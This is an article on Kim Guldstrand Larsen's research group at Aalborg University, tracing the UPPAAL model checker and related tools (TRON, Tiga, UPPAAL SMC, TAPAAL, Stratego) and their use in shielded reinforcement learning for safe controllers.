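# Kim Guldstrand Larsen's research group at Aalborg: its people, its verification tools and its work on safe learning

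## How the group formed around the UPPAAL model checker, 1995 to 2010

Kim Guldstrand Larsen, professor of computer science at Aalborg University in Denmark since 1993, leads a group that builds software for proving what a computer-controlled system can and cannot do. Its best-known program, UPPAAL, checks models of systems where timing matters, such as pacemakers and communication protocols. The work bears on the safety of artificial intelligence because a learned controller may do well on average and still do something disastrous in a rare situation. Larsen and his colleagues try to prove limits on what such a controller can do, and then let it learn within those limits. Aalborg University lists one of his projects as "Scalable analysis and Synthesis of Safe, Secure and Optimal Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems". Cyber-physical systems are machines in which software controls a physical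 process.

The group started from model checking, which automatically searches all behaviours of a model to see whether a property always holds. Testing a refrigerator's controller, by contrast, covers only the runs that the tester thought of trying. When a property fails, UPPAAL can return a trace, the sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

Much of the group's work concerns safety properties, which require that a system never leave a given set of acceptable states. For example, a cold room must never get warmer than 8 degrees, or two trains must never be on a crossing at the same time.

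A strategy is a rule that gives the action or actions a controller may take in each state. Machine learning researchers call it a policy. A strategy can leave some choice open, for instance by allowing the compressor to be either on or off at 5 degrees but only on at 7.9.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which each action leads to each possible next state with a given probability. If the controller switches the compressor off at 5 degrees, the model might give a 90% chance that the temperature is 6 degrees a few minutes later and a 10% chance that it is 7, because somebody may open the door.

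Reinforcement learning finds a strategy by trial and error, using rewards or costs such as the price of electricity. The learner looks for a strategy with a low expected cost, but such a strategy can still let a room get too warm now and then.

In 1995, UPPAAL was meant to check designs that engineers had already drawn up, and it used no learning. The main difficulty was verifying the designs' timing.

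### Clocks and zones

UPPAAL checks systems in which timing matters, such as a brake that fails if it responds half a second late. It models them as timed automata, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in 1990. A timed automaton is a state diagram with clocks that all run at the same speed, and its steps can depend on how much time has passed. As UPPAAL's *Introduction* explains, a step can reset clocks to zero and can have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold before the automaton may take the step. A node of the diagram, called a location, can have an invariant, which limits how long the automaton may stay there.

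Clocks take real values, so even a tiny automaton has infinitely many states and no program can visit them one by one. UPPAAL groups them into zones. A zone is the set of all clock values that satisfy certain upper and lower bounds on the clocks and on the differences between them. Take two clocks, x and y, which both start at 0, and a step that is possible when x is between 3 and 5 and that resets x. UPPAAL works out the result as follows:

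1. It lets time pass. The clocks advance together, so x = y, with any value from 0 up.
2. It applies the guard. Now x = y and 3 ≤ x ≤ 5.
3. It resets x. Now x = 0 and 3 ≤ y ≤ 5.

The automaton may have taken the step after 3 time units, or 4.2, or 4.21. One zone represents all of these infinitely many cases. The search then continues from that zone. As time passes, y stays between 3 and 5 units ahead of x. Suppose the next step leads to an error and its guard requires x ≥ 2 and y ≤ 4. By the time x reaches 2, y is at least 5, so the automaton can never reach the error, whatever the timing.

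Larsen (2002), in *UPPAAL Implementation Secrets*, described how the program stores and searches zones. It stores each zone as a table of bounds on the differences between pairs of clocks, including an extra clock that always reads 0 so that a bound on a single clock, such as y ≤ 5, fits the same format. A shortest-path calculation tightens the bounds so that each zone has exactly one table, in time that grows with the cube of the number of clocks. The program keeps a waiting list of zones to explore and a passed list of zones it has already explored. It takes a zone from the waiting list and drops it if a passed zone at the same location contains it. Otherwise it computes the zones that can follow and adds them to the waiting list. The search ends when it reaches the state it is looking for or the waiting list is empty.

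### Two universities

Larsen began his doctoral studies at Carnegie Mellon University under Dana Scott and received his doctorate from Edinburgh in 1986 under Robin Milner. According to an Aalborg University CV with entries dated between 2015 and May 2018, he had supervised more than 21 doctoral students to completion and 12 postdoctoral researchers, and was still supervising 8 doctoral students and 7 postdocs when it was written.

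Larsen created UPPAAL with Wang Yi and Paul Pettersson, two computer scientists at Uppsala University in Sweden. Academia Europaea's *Kim Guldstrand Larsen* records that he spent half of 1995 there as a visiting professor. In 1994, Wang and Pettersson had published a method with Mats Daniels for verifying timed systems by solving constraints. Wang gave the first official presentation of UPPAAL at a conference in Aarhus in April 1995. The name combines UPPsala and AALborg, as Wang (2012) explained to his students in *Modeling & Analysis of Timed Systems*.

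The programming was also split between Aalborg and Uppsala. In 2002 Larsen named Gerd Behrmann, Alexandre David and Johan Bengtsson as the main implementers, listing Behrmann among the Aalborg collaborators and the other two at Uppsala. In 2013 CAV, the leading conference on computer-aided verification, gave its annual award jointly to Larsen, Pettersson and Wang for UPPAAL. According to the announcement, UPPAAL was used in 1997 to find and correct an error in a Bang & Olufsen protocol for messages between audio and video components, and the tool had been downloaded over 100,000 times.

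### How the tool outlived its programmers

Research software tends to disappear when the student who wrote it leaves. *Developing Uppaal over 15 years*, by Behrmann, David and colleagues (the three founders and two of the main programmers), explains how UPPAAL survived. Professors do not have time to write C++, so master's and doctoral students write it, and they care, "rightfully so", about their own theses. At UPPAAL, some doctoral students stayed long enough to create a solid design, and the team pressed those who joined later to keep to it whether they liked it or not.

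Programmers at the different sites worked on one shared code base, which held every variant of the tool. Each variant had its own module, with developers responsible for maintaining it. Programmers had to make sure that any code they committed compiled, and had to run any code they released through the regression tests, a set of models with known answers. The developers report that breaking these rules "produces heated reactions". When a model revealed a bug, they added that model to the tests. If the bug was new, they also did a binary search through the revisions to find the change that had caused it.

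The group did not verify UPPAAL itself, though Behrmann and colleagues concede that one might expect this of the makers of a verification tool. They write that "research is not there yet", because the engine and its variants ran to more than 200,000 lines of C++ and were full of algorithms that are hard to prove correct. Anyone who relies on a proof from UPPAAL therefore also relies on an engine that its makers have only tested. Version 3.2, from October 2001, had about 22,000 lines of C++. By 2010 the code had grown so large that new team members struggled to find their way around it. Outside collaborators struggled even more, and there was little documentation beyond the comments in the code.

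The first lesson on Larsen's list in 2002 was "Driven by case-studies", and one such case was a steel plant in Ghent. Ansgar Fehnker, Thomas Hune, Larsen and Pettersson used UPPAAL, a tool for checking designs, to find a production schedule for the plant. They checked whether a model of the plant could reach a state in which every load of steel was finished on time. If it can, the trace to that state is the schedule. Without help, the search ran out of time or memory beyond two loads. After adding guides, which are hints in the model that steer the search, they obtained a schedule for 60 loads in 2,257 seconds, though on a computer with more memory. The developers later used guiding in CORA, a variant of UPPAAL that looks for the lowest-cost way to reach a goal.

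The engine also became much faster. Behrmann and colleagues ran successive versions on the same computer, with a limit of two hours and 900 megabytes. On a benchmark model called Fischer7, version 3.2.12 did not finish, version 3.4.6 took 4,706 seconds, and version 4.0.11, released in February 2010, took 0.4 seconds. The gain was smaller on some other models. On CSMA7, for example, the time fell from 40.7 seconds with version 3.4.6 to 0.2 seconds with version 4.0.11.

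Academics get less credit for building tools than for theory, and the developers doubted that research tools had much of a future unless people outside universities used them. In response, Larsen and others founded a company, UP4ALL, which sells a version of UPPAAL for commercial use. Pettersson (2011), in *Formal Methods Applied in Industry*, dates the sale of licences to "recent years", so the tool had existed for a long time before it had paying customers. Universities still use it free for non-commercial work, and under the terms in UPPAAL's *Academic Licenses* everybody else needs a commercial licence.

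### Students, hires and partners

The staff changed almost completely over the years. UPPAAL's *Contact the Team*, from about 2005, lists fifteen people from several universities. Aalborg University's *The new version of UPPAAL gathers the best in one tool* (2023) lists six developers, and UPPAAL's more recent *Team* also lists six. Only Larsen and Marius Mikučionis appear in all three.

Not all of these people were Larsen's students. In about 2005, Mikučionis was a doctoral student at Aalborg, but Behrmann was already an associate professor there and David, who had come from the Uppsala group, was an assistant professor. Marco Muñiz took his doctorate at Freiburg, under Andreas Podelski and Bernd Westphal, and is now an associate professor in Larsen's group. Axel Legay worked with the group from INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. Christian Schilling and Jiří Srba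 have written with Larsen on simulation relations, which compare the behaviour of two models step by step. Peter Gjøl Jensen and Astrid Horn Brorholt, who signed papers up to 2025 as Asger Horn Brorholt, are on the present development team. The team lists do not include supervisors' names, so being listed is evidence only of having worked on UPPAAL.

| Person | Relation to Larsen | Tool or topic |
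|---|---|---|
| Gerd Behrmann | Aalborg colleague; at NORDUnet, the Nordic research network, by about 2010 | UPPAAL's engine |
| Alexandre David | Hire from Uppsala | UPPAAL's engine; timed games |
| Marius Mikučionis | Doctoral student at Aalborg, later long-serving developer | TRON |
| Jiří Srba | Co-author | TAPAAL, a tool for Petri nets with time |
| Peter Gjøl Jensen | Member of the development team | UPPAAL Stratego, for learning strategies |
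| Axel Legay | Outside partner, INRIA | Statistical model checking; interfaces between timed components |
| Christian Schilling | Co-author | Simulation relations; shields |
| Marco Muñiz | Hire with a Freiburg doctorate | Ways to shorten the search; strategies for hybrid systems |
| Astrid Horn Brorholt | Member of the development team | Shields |

### TRON and the Danfoss thermostat

Mikučionis was working on testing before he became a doctoral student. His 2003 master's thesis, written with E. Sasnauskaite, was on testing with UPPAAL. This line of work led to TRON, a tool that compares a real device with a timed automaton while the device is running. Larsen, Mikucionis and colleagues (2005) tried TRON on an industrial product in *Testing Real-Time Embedded Software using UPPAAL-TRON*.

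TRON needs a model in two parts, one for the device and one for its surroundings, and takes the place of the surroundings during the test. It keeps the set of all model states that fit what has happened so far, stored as zones, and updates it after each event. It repeatedly chooses at random whether to send the device an input that the surroundings could produce, wait for an output or, rarely, restart. The test fails if the device does something that no state in the set allows or produces no output by a deadline.

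The researchers' standard of correctness takes the surroundings into account. Write i for the device, s for its specification, e for the surroundings and σ for any timed sequence of inputs and outputs that s and e together permit. The device conforms if, for every such σ,

out((i, e) after σ) ⊆ out((s, e) after σ),

where "out" means the possible outputs and delays. A fault that could only show itself in a room where the temperature jumps from low to high in an instant does not count if e rules out such jumps.

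The product was a Danfoss thermostat, the EKC 201/301, which controls cold rooms and supermarket refrigerators. Larsen and colleagues had no source code or design documents, so they built their model from a requirements specification and a user manual, both in ordinary prose, and by asking the engineers questions. The model had 18 automata, 14 clocks and 14 integer variables. The test computer had a poor connection to the thermostat. Signals passed over three network links, and the computer could not set the sensor readings, so the researchers had to fake temperature changes through a calibration setting. They left out functions that depended on the other sensors.

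TRON was fast enough for the device being tested. The set of possible states usually held fewer than a few hundred zones, and a set of about 100 took a few milliseconds to update. The largest set, with around 3,000 zones, took about 300 milliseconds, which would be too slow for a device with tighter deadlines.

TRON also found many discrepancies, but many came from mistakes in the model. In the first model, for example, clearing a temperature alarm reset it completely, so it would sound again if the room stayed warm. The real thermostat only stops the noise and keeps the alarm state until the temperature falls. Danfoss confirmed that this was intended, and the researchers changed the model. Defrosting also began earlier or ended later than the model allowed because the thermostat's internal timer was imprecise, so they loosened the model's tolerance. They describe no confirmed fault in the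 thermostat, a mature product that had been on sale for years, so the study is better evidence that TRON can detect a mismatch than that it finds bugs.

The mismatches matter more than the missing bugs for the group's later work on controllers. A model checker proves things about a model, and experienced researchers working from the manufacturer's documents got this model wrong several times. The documents allowed three readings of how long an alarm should stay silent after a defrost. When the researchers asked which was right, Danfoss's engineers could not say without going back to old source code, and chose the reading that best matched their other products.

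## New tools for games, statistics and Petri nets, 2005 to 2015

In 2005 an engineer designing a thermostat could check the design with UPPAAL and test the finished product with TRON, but still had to work out the control rules by hand. Over the next decade, Larsen's group and its partners built two tools that later made safe learning possible. UPPAAL Tiga computes control rules from a model and a safety property. UPPAAL SMC simulates models that are too complicated to search exhaustively and estimates how often an event occurs. The group later combined the two in UPPAAL Stratego, which solves a game to find which actions are safe and uses simulated runs to find which of those use little time, energy or other resources.

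### Computing a controller

An ordinary model checker looks for any sequence of steps that leads to an error, regardless of who or what takes them. But a controller chooses only some of the steps. A thermostat, for example, controls when the compressor runs but not when somebody opens the door. A safety game models the controller and its environment as two players, and the controller's goal is to stay in safe states whatever the environment does.

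Take a game with four states, A, B, C and Bad. From A, action a leads to B or C, as the environment chooses, and action b leads to B. In B the controller can stay where it is. Every action from C leads to Bad. To solve the game, find the states from which the controller can stay safe for ever:

1. Start with every state except Bad, which leaves A, B and C.
2. Remove any state that has no action certain to stay inside this set. C goes, because all its actions lead to Bad.
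3. Check A and B against the smaller set. At A, the environment could answer action a by moving to C, so a is no longer safe. Action b still leads to B, so A stays.
4. Check again. Nothing more drops out, so the controller can stay safe from A and from B.

W is the set of states that remain. In each state of W, the most permissive strategy allows every action whose possible outcomes all lie in W. Here it allows b at A and staying put at B. Any controller that uses a at A gives the environment a chance to win, so every safe controller uses only the allowed actions. If A had a third action that also led to B, the strategy would allow both that action and b, and the choice between them could depend on something else, such as the price of electricity.

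For a safety property, any mixture of the actions on the list is safe. No such list works in general when the controller has to reach a goal, because a controller that may either wait or move towards the goal can obey the list by waiting every time and never arrive.

Behrmann, Cougnard and colleagues (2007) presented UPPAAL-Tiga, a tool that solves such games for timed automata. The user marks each step as controllable or uncontrollable and states the property. Tiga then produces a strategy that specifies, for each state, whether the controller should wait or take a particular action. Suppose the environment can move from location A to location C once a clock x has passed 2. To prevent this, the controller may wait or take b while x is below 2, but must take b when x reaches 2. Tiga represents the clock values with zones, as UPPAAL does. Cutting the unsafe values out of a zone can leave a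 shape that no single zone describes, so the programmers put much of their work into code for subtracting, splitting and merging zones.

The four-step method above starts from a complete list of states, which may be too long to write down for a large game. In 2005 Franck Cassez, David, Emmanuel Fleury, Larsen and Didier Lime published an algorithm that explores a timed game while solving it, so it can finish long before it has visited every state, according to UPPAAL's website. On large examples the 2007 tool was more than 1,000 times faster than the 2005 prototype and used a hundredth of the memory. Behrmann and colleagues attributed this to moving the algorithm into UPPAAL's shared code and to improvements in the zone operations. If the controller cannot win, Tiga can produce a counter-strategy for the environment as proof. The user can play against either a winning strategy or a counter-strategy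 in the simulator.

Tiga's first industrial user was Skov A/S, a Danish company that makes climate control systems for pig and poultry stables. Tiga computed the controller, and two commercial engineering programs, Simulink and Real-Time Workshop, simulated it and generated production code. Other researchers applied Tiga to Dala, a robot whose task is to take pictures and send them to Earth during short transmission windows. Behrmann and colleagues report no measurements from either case, so these cases show that people could use the tool but not how well its controllers worked.

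The 2007 version could produce a strategy that no real controller can carry out, one that stays safe only by acting infinitely often in a finite time, so that the dangerous moment never comes. Its strategies also relied on always having the exact state, whereas a real thermostat has only its sensor readings. Later that year, Cassez, David, Larsen, Lime and Jean-François Raskin published a method for strategies based on limited observations. Any mistakes in a model, such as those in the first model of the Danfoss thermostat, also carry over to the controller computed from it.

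The group also used games to design systems in parts. ECDAR, which it built with Legay at INRIA and Andrzej Wąsowski at the IT University of Copenhagen, checks whether one timed specification refines another. For example, a part guaranteed to answer within 3 seconds can replace one guaranteed to answer within 5. Engineers can combine the specifications of several parts and check the combination against a specification of the whole system before building the parts.

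### Estimating probabilities from simulated runs

Tiga and UPPAAL both depend on clocks that run at one steady speed, but the temperature of a room changes at a rate that depends on the heater and the rooms next door. A heated room is a hybrid system, which combines continuous change with discrete switches. For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can always decide whether a bad state is reachable. Statistical model checking simulates many runs instead of searching exhaustively. It counts how many runs have a given property and uses this to estimate the property's probability, with a stated error and confidence. *UPPAAL-SMC* (Bulychev, David and colleagues, 2012) surveys the tool that the group built for this.

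A timed automaton defines which behaviours are possible but not how likely they are, so UPPAAL SMC adds probabilities to simulate it. If a component must act within a time limit, the program picks its waiting time uniformly at random from the permitted range. If there is no limit, it uses an exponential distribution with a rate set by the user. When several components are waiting, the one with the shortest waiting time acts first. *Uppaal SMC Tutorial* (David, Larsen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which one component waits between 0 and 1 time units and another between 0 and 2. Half the time, the second waits longer than 1, so the first always acts before it. Otherwise, each is equally likely to act first. The first component therefore acts first with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

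A standard result in statistics, the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality, gives a number of runs that is always enough. Let ε be the largest acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The number of runs N has to satisfy

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = δ = 0.05, this is 3.689 / 0.005, or 738 runs when rounded up. The number of runs does not depend on the size of the model, which is why simulation can handle models that are too large to search. But cutting the error ε to 0.005 takes 73,778 runs, a hundred times as many.

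David and colleagues call this bound too conservative for practical use. UPPAAL SMC instead recalculates a Clopper-Pearson interval, a range of plausible values for a probability, after each run and stops when the interval is narrower than 2ε. In the tutorial's main example, trains share a single-track bridge, and some arrive more often than others. UPPAAL SMC needed 383 runs to estimate the chance that the least frequent train reaches the bridge within 100 time units, and the interval was 0.502 to 0.602. The most frequent train needed only 36 runs and reached the bridge in all of them, which gave an interval from 0.903 to 1. If the true probability were 0.903, 36 successes in a row would happen only about 2.5% of the time.

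Elsewhere, though, the tutorial reports 738 runs for one estimate and 73,778 for a more precise one, exactly the numbers the older formula gives. Those examples probably date from before the method changed. The current manual, UPPAAL's *Verifying Requirements*, confirms that the tool uses Clopper-Pearson intervals for probabilities and Student's t-distribution for averages. The usual guarantee for a Clopper-Pearson interval assumes that the number of runs was fixed in advance, so stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough can weaken that guarantee somewhat.

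Often the user only needs to know whether a probability is above some threshold. For this the tool uses Abraham Wald's sequential test, which compares the evidence for "clearly above" and "clearly below" after each run and stops when the evidence favours one strongly enough. Five tests of whether the slowest train's probability was at least 0.2 each took 49 to 67 runs. A similar test can compare two probabilities without estimating either.

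Simulation cannot prove that a controller never fails. If a controller fails in one run out of 10,000, the chance that 738 runs contain no failure is 0.9999 to the power of 738, or about 93%, so the tool would most likely not detect the fault. Each run also covers a limited time, so a fault that takes longer to develop will not show up. The result also depends on the assumed probabilities, and an even spread of waiting times may be only a guess. For hybrid models, the program calculates continuous change in small fixed steps, and David and colleagues warn that the step size can affect the answer.

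### The Herschel satellite

The group used search and simulation together to analyse the control software of the Herschel space telescope. The software, written by the Danish company Terma, has 32 tasks that share one processor and six other resources, and more urgent tasks can interrupt less urgent ones. Terma needed to know whether every task would always meet its deadline. The standard calculation could not rule out a late finish for one task, PrimaryFunctions, in one of Herschel's operating modes, but nobody had seen a missed deadline in testing.

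The standard calculation allows a task to take anything from no time up to its longest time, which is pessimistic. An earlier Aalborg study instead assumed that each task always took its longest time, and found that every deadline was met. In *Schedulability of Herschel Revisited Using Statistical Model Checking*, David, Larsen and colleagues let each task take any time between a shortest and a longest value. They had no data on the shortest times, so they set each one at a percentage of the longest and varied the percentage.

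When one task interrupts another, the interrupted task's clock has to stop, and no algorithm can decide for every model with such clocks whether a deadline can be missed. UPPAAL therefore searched a set of behaviours that included all the possible ones and some impossible ones. If this search finds no missed deadline, the model has none, but a missed deadline that it does find may come from an impossible run. A missed deadline found by simulation can happen in the model, but simulated runs without one don't prove that every deadline will be met. David and colleagues write that the chance of hitting an error "might be very low and we are out of luck".

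The search proved that every task met its deadline when the shortest running times were at least 90% of the longest, and simulation found missed deadlines when they were 73% or less. Between those values, neither method was conclusive. Quicker tasks can cause delays because a task that finishes early changes the order in which the others get shared resources, and an urgent task may then have to wait for a resource that a less urgent task has already taken.

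Without measured shortest times, the study could not establish which of these ranges the real satellite was in, but it showed Terma what to measure. The analysis also covers the model's 32 tasks under every combination of timings in the proved range, which no number of test runs could have done.

### Jiří Srba and TAPAAL

Larsen's colleague Jiří Srba founded TAPAAL, a program for drawing, simulating and verifying timed-arc Petri nets. Srba took his master's degree in Brno and, according to Aalborg University, his doctorate in 2003 at BRICS, a research school at Aarhus University. He has worked at Aalborg since 2005, according to NetVerify's *Jiri Srba View*, and has been a professor there since 2018.

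A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which take tokens from some places and put tokens into others. It suits systems in which many things happen at once, because each token can stand for a separate message, job or machine. In a timed-arc Petri net, every token has an age, and each arc from a place to a transition has an interval that limits the ages of the tokens the transition can take. If a token stands for a message awaiting a reply, an arc marked [0, 5] lets the transition "reply received" take the token until it is 5 seconds old, and an arc marked [5, 8] lets the transition "send again" take it between 5 and 8 seconds. TAPAAL can then check, for instance, whether the sender could ever have more than three copies of a message in circulation.

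The best outside evidence on TAPAAL comes from the Model Checking Contest, an annual comparison of tools on Petri nets from many research groups. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026), presented in June, covers six tools and 147 models. TAPAAL won two new awards, one for computing the most correct values (200,985) and one for values that no other competitor found (18,002). All 182,819 of its answers that counted in the reliability check were correct. The organisers also report that these awards matched the points ranking in every category but one, which implies that TAPAAL came first on points for reachability and for both of the contest's temporal logics, LTL and CTL. TAPAAL (2026) lists gold medals in the same three categories for 2025, when the tool earned its first certificate for 100% reliability.

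The contest does not test timing, the feature that sets TAPAAL apart. The contest's models are untimed: ordinary nets and "coloured" nets, whose tokens carry data. The medals therefore show that Srba's team has a very strong engine for untimed nets. ITS-Tools, from Sorbonne University, did better than TAPAAL on general properties such as freedom from deadlock, and TAPAAL does not enter the category that requires counting all of a net's states.

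Statistical model checking has since spread to TAPAAL. Version 4.0, from June 2025, can simulate nets with random timing, and the paper describing this won the best paper award at that year's Petri net conference. In February 2026 the developers released a fix for precision errors in the new engine. Gonzalez, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *TAPAAL HyperLTL*, added support for properties that compare several runs. One such property is that nobody can work out a secret by watching a system's public behaviour, which cannot be checked from a single run. Peter Gjøl Jensen, one of the developers of UPPAAL Stratego, wrote that paper with Srba and colleagues in Aalborg and Berlin.

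Srba has also applied these methods to computer networks, where a failed link can send traffic along routes that nobody has checked. According to Aalborg University's project list, he and Larsen worked under the network researcher Stefan Schmid from 2020 to 2024 as joint leaders of a project on predicting the effects of such failures.

### Where the tool builders went

Alexandre David worked on nearly all of these programs. He co-wrote the papers on Tiga, ECDAR and UPPAAL SMC, the 2012 paper on TAPAAL 2.0, and the 2015 paper that introduced UPPAAL Stratego. He also helped Larsen supervise Danny Bøgsted Poulsen, whose thesis, *Statistical Model Checking of Rich Models and Properties*, grew out of the work on UPPAAL SMC. The publication list on David's Aalborg University page ends in 2015, and the page now describes him as "On permanent leave". People such as Mikučionis and Jensen maintained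 the tools after he left.

Before joining the group, Axel Legay worked at the University of Liège in Belgium and then at Carnegie Mellon under Edmund Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking. An undated profile from the Irish software research centre Lero, *Axel Legay*, describes him as the full-time leader of a team of 32 researchers at INRIA and a part-time professor at Aalborg. It also describes him as a founder of statistical model checking and lists malware analysis and learning algorithms among his newer interests. He is now a professor at UCLouvain in Belgium.

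In 2017 Legay edited *Models, Algorithms, Logics and Tools*, a book of essays for Larsen's sixtieth birthday, with Luca Aceto, Giorgio Bacci, Giovanni Bacci, Anna Ingólfsdóttir and Radu Mardare. Such a book is good evidence of who had worked with Larsen or valued his work, but not of whom he taught. Poulsen's thesis names Larsen as supervisor, while Legay and Srba trained at other universities and brought their own research interests to Aalborg.

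## Learning controllers inside a safety strategy, 2014 to 2023

UPPAAL Tiga lists every action that keeps a controller safe, but not which one has the lowest cost. In 2014 David, Larsen, Legay and Didier Lime worked on this with three Aalborg students, Peter Gjøl Jensen, Mathias Grund Sørensen and Jakob Haahr Taankvist. Their paper, *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost*, added reinforcement learning to Tiga to produce strategies that kept to a time limit in the worst case and had a nearly minimal cost on average. Jensen and Taankvist had developed a learning method of this kind in their master's thesis, *Learning Optimal Scheduling for Time Uncertain Settings*, submitted that June.

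A year later David, Jensen, Larsen, Mikučionis and Taankvist built the idea into a tool others could use and described it in *Uppaal Stratego* (2015).

### How UPPAAL Stratego works

The user supplies one model with costs and probabilities, and Stratego works on it in four steps:

1. It drops the costs and probabilities. Every random event becomes a move by an opponent, who may do anything that had some chance of happening.
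2. Tiga solves this safety game and returns the most permissive safe strategy, σ.
3. Stratego puts the costs and probabilities back, and a learning algorithm looks for the cheapest behaviour that uses only actions in σ.
4. UPPAAL SMC estimates the learned strategy's cost, or the probability of some event.

One of the learning algorithms, Q-learning, estimates a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This is the expected cost of taking a in s and then acting as cheaply as possible. When the learner has to stay inside σ,

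Q(s, a) = the average of [cost of this step + the smallest Q(s′, a′) with a′ in σ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. The learner takes the minimum over safe actions only, so it never plans on an unsafe shortcut later. Q-learning works these values out from sampled runs. A second algorithm, M-learning, first uses the model to approximate the transition probabilities and costs, as *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021) explains. Clocks and water levels take infinitely many values, so Stratego groups states into regions and refines the regions as it learns.

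In an example on UPPAAL's website, a traveller must get from Aalborg to "Sydney" within 60 minutes. A bike takes 42 to 45 minutes. A car takes at most 20 minutes in easy traffic, but one trip in eleven runs into heavy traffic and can take up to 140 minutes. A train takes up to 35 minutes after a short wait, but one in eleven is cancelled.

| Strategy | Mean trip in minutes | Arrival within 60 minutes |
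|---|---|---|
| Random choices | about 28 | about 97% of runs |
| Safe strategy from Tiga | about 33 | proved |
| Learned for speed alone | 15.4 | about 94% of runs |
| Learned for speed inside the safe strategy | 22.4 | follows from the safe strategy |

A learner that optimizes only for speed takes the car. The safe strategy rules out the car but allows the traveller to try for a train in the first ten minutes or so, while there is still time to go back for the bike. Learning inside the safe strategy finds this option and saves more than ten minutes on average. Although the traveller has to reach a goal, the deadline makes it possible to list the safe actions, because anyone who waits too long has already broken the rule.

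Stratego cannot check the learned strategy exhaustively, because UPPAAL's search needs a strategy written in terms of zones, and learned strategies do not have that form. The guarantee comes from step 2, since the learned strategy only picks actions in σ.

### Cruise control in simulation

In one example on UPPAAL's website, a car follows another and must stay more than 5 metres behind it. Once a second, each car accelerates, brakes or keeps its speed, and the follower has to choose first. When the follower chose at random, it came too close in about 85% of simulated runs of 100 seconds.

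Tiga found a strategy that keeps a safe distance from the car in front, whatever that car does. This strategy is not much use on its own, since a car that stays parked or drives backwards is also safe. Stratego then learned to keep the total distance small while staying within the safe strategy, and the mean distance fell from 138 to 24. All of these results come from simulation.

Tiga cannot handle continuous motion, so the modellers had to write an approximation by hand, with whole-number speeds and distances updated once a second. In a simulated run, it agreed with the continuous model at every whole second. Someone has to find and check an approximation like this for each new system, and many systems may not have a simple one.

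### Who restricted a learner first

Researchers now call a strategy like σ a shield. The word comes from Graz University of Technology in Austria. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to protect hardware designs that were too complicated to verify, and learning was not yet involved. One of their examples is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The shield watches the controller's output and changes it only if it would break a rule, such as never giving both roads a green light at the same time. It must also interfere as little as possible, because the controller may be doing useful things that nobody wrote into the rules.

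*Shield Synthesis* and *Uppaal Stratego* appeared in the same volume of conference proceedings in 2015. The Aalborg researchers had published their method of restricting a learner with a safe strategy in 2014. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) also has a learner search for the best strategy inside a permissive one.

Two years later, the Graz researchers and colleagues in Texas and Bremen brought shields to reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) made the shield a separate component that can be built with very little knowledge of the learner, whereas Stratego came with its own learning algorithms. A separate shield also needs only a coarse model of the safety-relevant parts of the environment, so the learner can be a large neural network in a complicated world. The paper's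 discussion of related work does not mention Stratego.

Later accounts disagree about the dates. Brorholt's *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (2022) credits the word "shield" to Alshiekh and colleagues, but a paper Brorholt wrote with four colleagues a year later correctly credits the 2015 hardware paper. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, mostly from the Graz group, dates the first work on shielded reinforcement learning to 2018, yet it also lists Stratego as a form of shielding. Citing a 1987 paper, the review traces the general idea to supervisory control theory, in which a high-level controller disables some actions of a lower-level one. Neither group invented that idea, but Aalborg restricted a reinforcement learner before Graz did, and Graz supplied the name and a version that works with other people's learners.

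Florian Lorber worked with both groups. At Graz, where he was in a different institute from Bloem's, he published on testing timed systems from 2012 to 2015, mostly with Bernhard Aichernig (Graz University of Technology, *Florian Lorber's Publications*). By 2020 he was at Aalborg, where he, Jensen and Larsen wrote *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), a paper on shields for timed systems, with Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and Alexander Palmisano from Graz. It used Tiga to compute the shields and credited the Aalborg group with early work on combining shields and learning. Lorber, Larsen and Jensen also supervised Brorholt's master's thesis. Lorber has since moved to Silicon Austria Labs and has given a guest lecture on UPPAAL in Graz, using slides from Aalborg.

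### A shield for a bouncing ball

Stratego can learn a strategy for a hybrid system, but Tiga cannot compute a safe one for the learner to stay inside. The cruise control modellers had solved this problem by hand. Brorholt's thesis gave a way to compute an approximate shield outside UPPAAL and load it into Stratego. Brorholt, Jensen, Larsen, Lorber and Christian Schilling developed this into a general method in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023).

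Their main example is a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. The ball's state is its height p and velocity v. Each bounce reverses the velocity and multiplies it by a random factor between 0.85 and 0.97, so the ball slowly loses energy. Every 0.1 seconds the player decides whether to hit the ball downwards, which works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up. The ball counts as dead if it is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at 1 metre per second or less. Each hit adds a penalty of 1, so the player tries to hit as rarely as possible.

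With a penalty of 1,000 for a dead ball but no shield, Stratego learned a strategy that needs about 48 hits in two minutes. The strategy looks good on average but is not safe.

To compute a shield, Brorholt and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They divide the range of heights and velocities into square cells with sides of length γ.
2. In each cell they place a grid of n points per dimension. With n = 4 and two dimensions, that makes 16 points.
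3. For each point and each action, they simulate the ball for 0.1 seconds and record the cell in which it ends up. For the random loss of speed at a bounce they use the worst case.
4. They treat the cells as the states of a safety game. The player chooses an action, and the environment chooses any of the cells recorded for it.
5. They solve the game, and the list of safe actions for each cell is the shield.
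6. Stratego learns a cheap strategy under the shield.

In most cells the shield either allows both actions or marks the ball as already lost. It forces the player to hit only in a narrow band between these areas.

With γ = 0.01 there are 3.6 million cells. With two actions and 16 points per cell, that makes about 115 million short simulations. The whole computation took 19 minutes on a desktop processor.

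Brorholt and colleagues compared this with JuliaReach, a tool that Schilling had helped to write. Rather than sampling, JuliaReach computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the ball can reach from a cell, so a shield based on it is safe by construction. Computing the shield this way took 41 hours, about 130 times as long as with sampling. With a coarser time step, JuliaReach still needed more than 24 hours and could not show that the ball's starting position was safe. The ball is an easy case for JuliaReach because its motion between bounces follows linear equations.

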